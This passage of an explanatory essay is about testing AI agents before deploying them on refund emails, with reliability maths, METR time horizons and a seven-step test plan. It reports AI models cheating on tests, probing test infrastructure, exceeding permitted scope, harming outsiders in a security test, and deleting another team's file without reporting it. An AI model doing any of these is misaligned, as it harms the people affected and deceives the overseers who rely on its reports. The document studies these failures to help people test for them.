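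The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To predict a chess computer's next move, one can assume that it wants to win and work out which move would help, without knowing anything about its program. The same method correctly predicts much of the cheating by models in tests. After Kouremetis told models not to search the internet for solutions, cheating shifted towards probing the test's infrastructure, as one would expect of an agent that wanted to pass. But Dennett's method would fail to predict the result of one of Vaid's experiments. An agent that wants its work accepted has little reason to copy a submission that a reviewer has already rejected, yet most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected.

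Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to think of these models as agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have produced. The comparison correctly suggests that a model's abilities will follow the conventions of the people who wrote its training text, as when "TL;DR:" helped GPT-2 to summarise articles. But it would not have helped anyone foresee that a model would take harmful action against outsiders during a security test, as one did. The incident is still consistent with the comparison, because markets and bureaucracies also do things that nobody planned.

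None of the four is reliable enough to replace a test, but they are useful for deciding what to test because each points to a different kind of difficult email.

| Description | A test it suggests for the email system |
|---|---|
| Text predictor | An order for a rare product whose name resembles a common one |
| Player of characters | An email that addresses the model as a manager who has already approved the refund |
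| Goal-directed agent | A complaint that the model could close faster by marking it as solved |
| Cultural technology | A refund request where the company's rules differ from what most shops do |

### Reliability over many steps

To handle a refund, the model might read the email, find the order, check the rules, work out the amount, make the payment and write to the customer. If each of these six steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Over 100 steps the same reliability gives:

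0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

To succeed 80 per cent of the time over 100 steps, the model would need to be about 99.8 per cent reliable at each step. A difference in reliability too small to notice in a short trial can therefore determine whether a long job is practical.

The steps in real jobs are not independent. A model that corrects half of its mistakes would finish 61 per cent of the 100-step jobs instead of 37 per cent. But a model that opens the wrong customer's account may then get every later step wrong.

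METR measures reliability on whole tasks instead of single steps. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given probability, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to a model's results, which one can write as:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which makes b about 0.8. Extending this curve to 99 per cent gives about half a minute. METR does not publish a length for 99 per cent, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few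 faulty ones could distort the result, so the half minute is only a rough indication of how quickly the length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

Horizons have grown very quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's latest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours in February would become about 46 hours by Astra's release in September. The two results are therefore consistent if the working week is also a 50 per cent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually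 are. Huxiu gives much lower figures for Astra, 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, but these may be the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

The best recent figures for task lengths at 80 per cent success come from the investor Ramez Naam, whom Faisal cites. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart work out to roughly 5 hours for Google's models and 11 hours for OpenAI's. He compared these with the companies' internal data on real work, which showed lengths of about 9 and 16 minutes respectively.

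The kind of task probably explains much of this gap. METR's original tasks are mostly programming problems with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while real work often depends on context and judgement. The November update added tasks of the latter kind, such as designing a test of AI systems for METR's own use, and no model produced a usable design. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, because AI abilities differ so much between types of task. None of these results directly measures how well a model answers customers.

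The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, partly because few of the test tasks were that long. METR (2026) estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite at the time would take a person eight hours or more. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

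An email that takes a clerk five minutes falls within all the recent horizons, even the 9 minutes from Google's internal data. But at 80 per cent success, one email in five would still go wrong.

Retrying a failed task may not help much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50 per cent chance of failure per attempt, two attempts would both fail on 25 per cent of tasks. With METR's split, and a 50 per cent chance of failure on the tasks with mixed results, both would fail on about 42 per cent. The company should run each test email several times to learn which ones the model always fails and which it fails only occasionally.

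### Models in the same category can behave very differently

The leading language models are all broad systems sold for similar work. A buyer can infer almost nothing from this about how often one of them will cheat. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent meant to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

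The cheating test covers 20 models. The table gives results for eight of them, some from the tracker's pages and others from Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
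| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The developer's name is not a dependable guide to a model's rate, since Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. An earlier model from the same company is not a dependable guide either. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Even a score of zero has a margin of error, since by the rule of three, zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

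These differences give the email company a good reason to start its trials with a model near the top of the table. But 0.8 per cent is an average over Gray Swan's scenarios, and the company's own prompt and tools could produce a very different rate.

### A testing procedure

The company can test its email system in seven steps. Each step leaves a gap, and some later steps partly cover gaps left by earlier ones.

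1. Staff write down exactly what they are testing: the version of the model, the full prompt, the tools, and who can send it text. This makes it possible to notice a change that ends the old bound. It won't reveal a change that the model's developer makes without telling customers.

2. They list the possible failures separately, such as a misfiled email, a false statement to a customer, a wrongful refund or a leak of personal data, and decide how often they could tolerate each. For a tolerable rate r, the rule of three requires about 3/r tests with no failure. Since the model can write any text, the list will always be incomplete.

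3. They run the whole system on a random sample of real emails, in a copy of the company's software where refunds move no money. Only this step gives a failure rate with a margin of error. The sample comes from past mail, however, and the model may behave differently if it treats the copy as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people they targeted were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

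4. They add difficult emails on purpose, including the four kinds in the earlier table, requests from people trying to trick the system, and ordinary emails with small changes in wording. This finds failures that a random sample would probably miss. Because staff chose these emails for their difficulty, the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

5. They read the full records of successful runs as well as failed ones, since a model can reach the right result by a forbidden route. METR has software flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar combination to look for cheating in old test results and warns that its method may have missed some cases. A model's written reasons also need checking against what it did.

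6. They limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. If that software refuses any refund over £20 and stops after 100 refunds a day, the system cannot lose more than £2,000 a day in refunds, however the model behaves. Larger refunds go to a person for approval. The limits do nothing about a rude or false reply, and people who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop looking closely.

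7. After launch, they check a random sample every day, and they repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or users change. Small samples detect problems slowly. Suppose the failure rate rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent and staff check 50 emails a day. Over a five-day week they would find about five failures instead of the usual one, which is enough to raise the alarm, but by then the system would have handled 10,000 emails.
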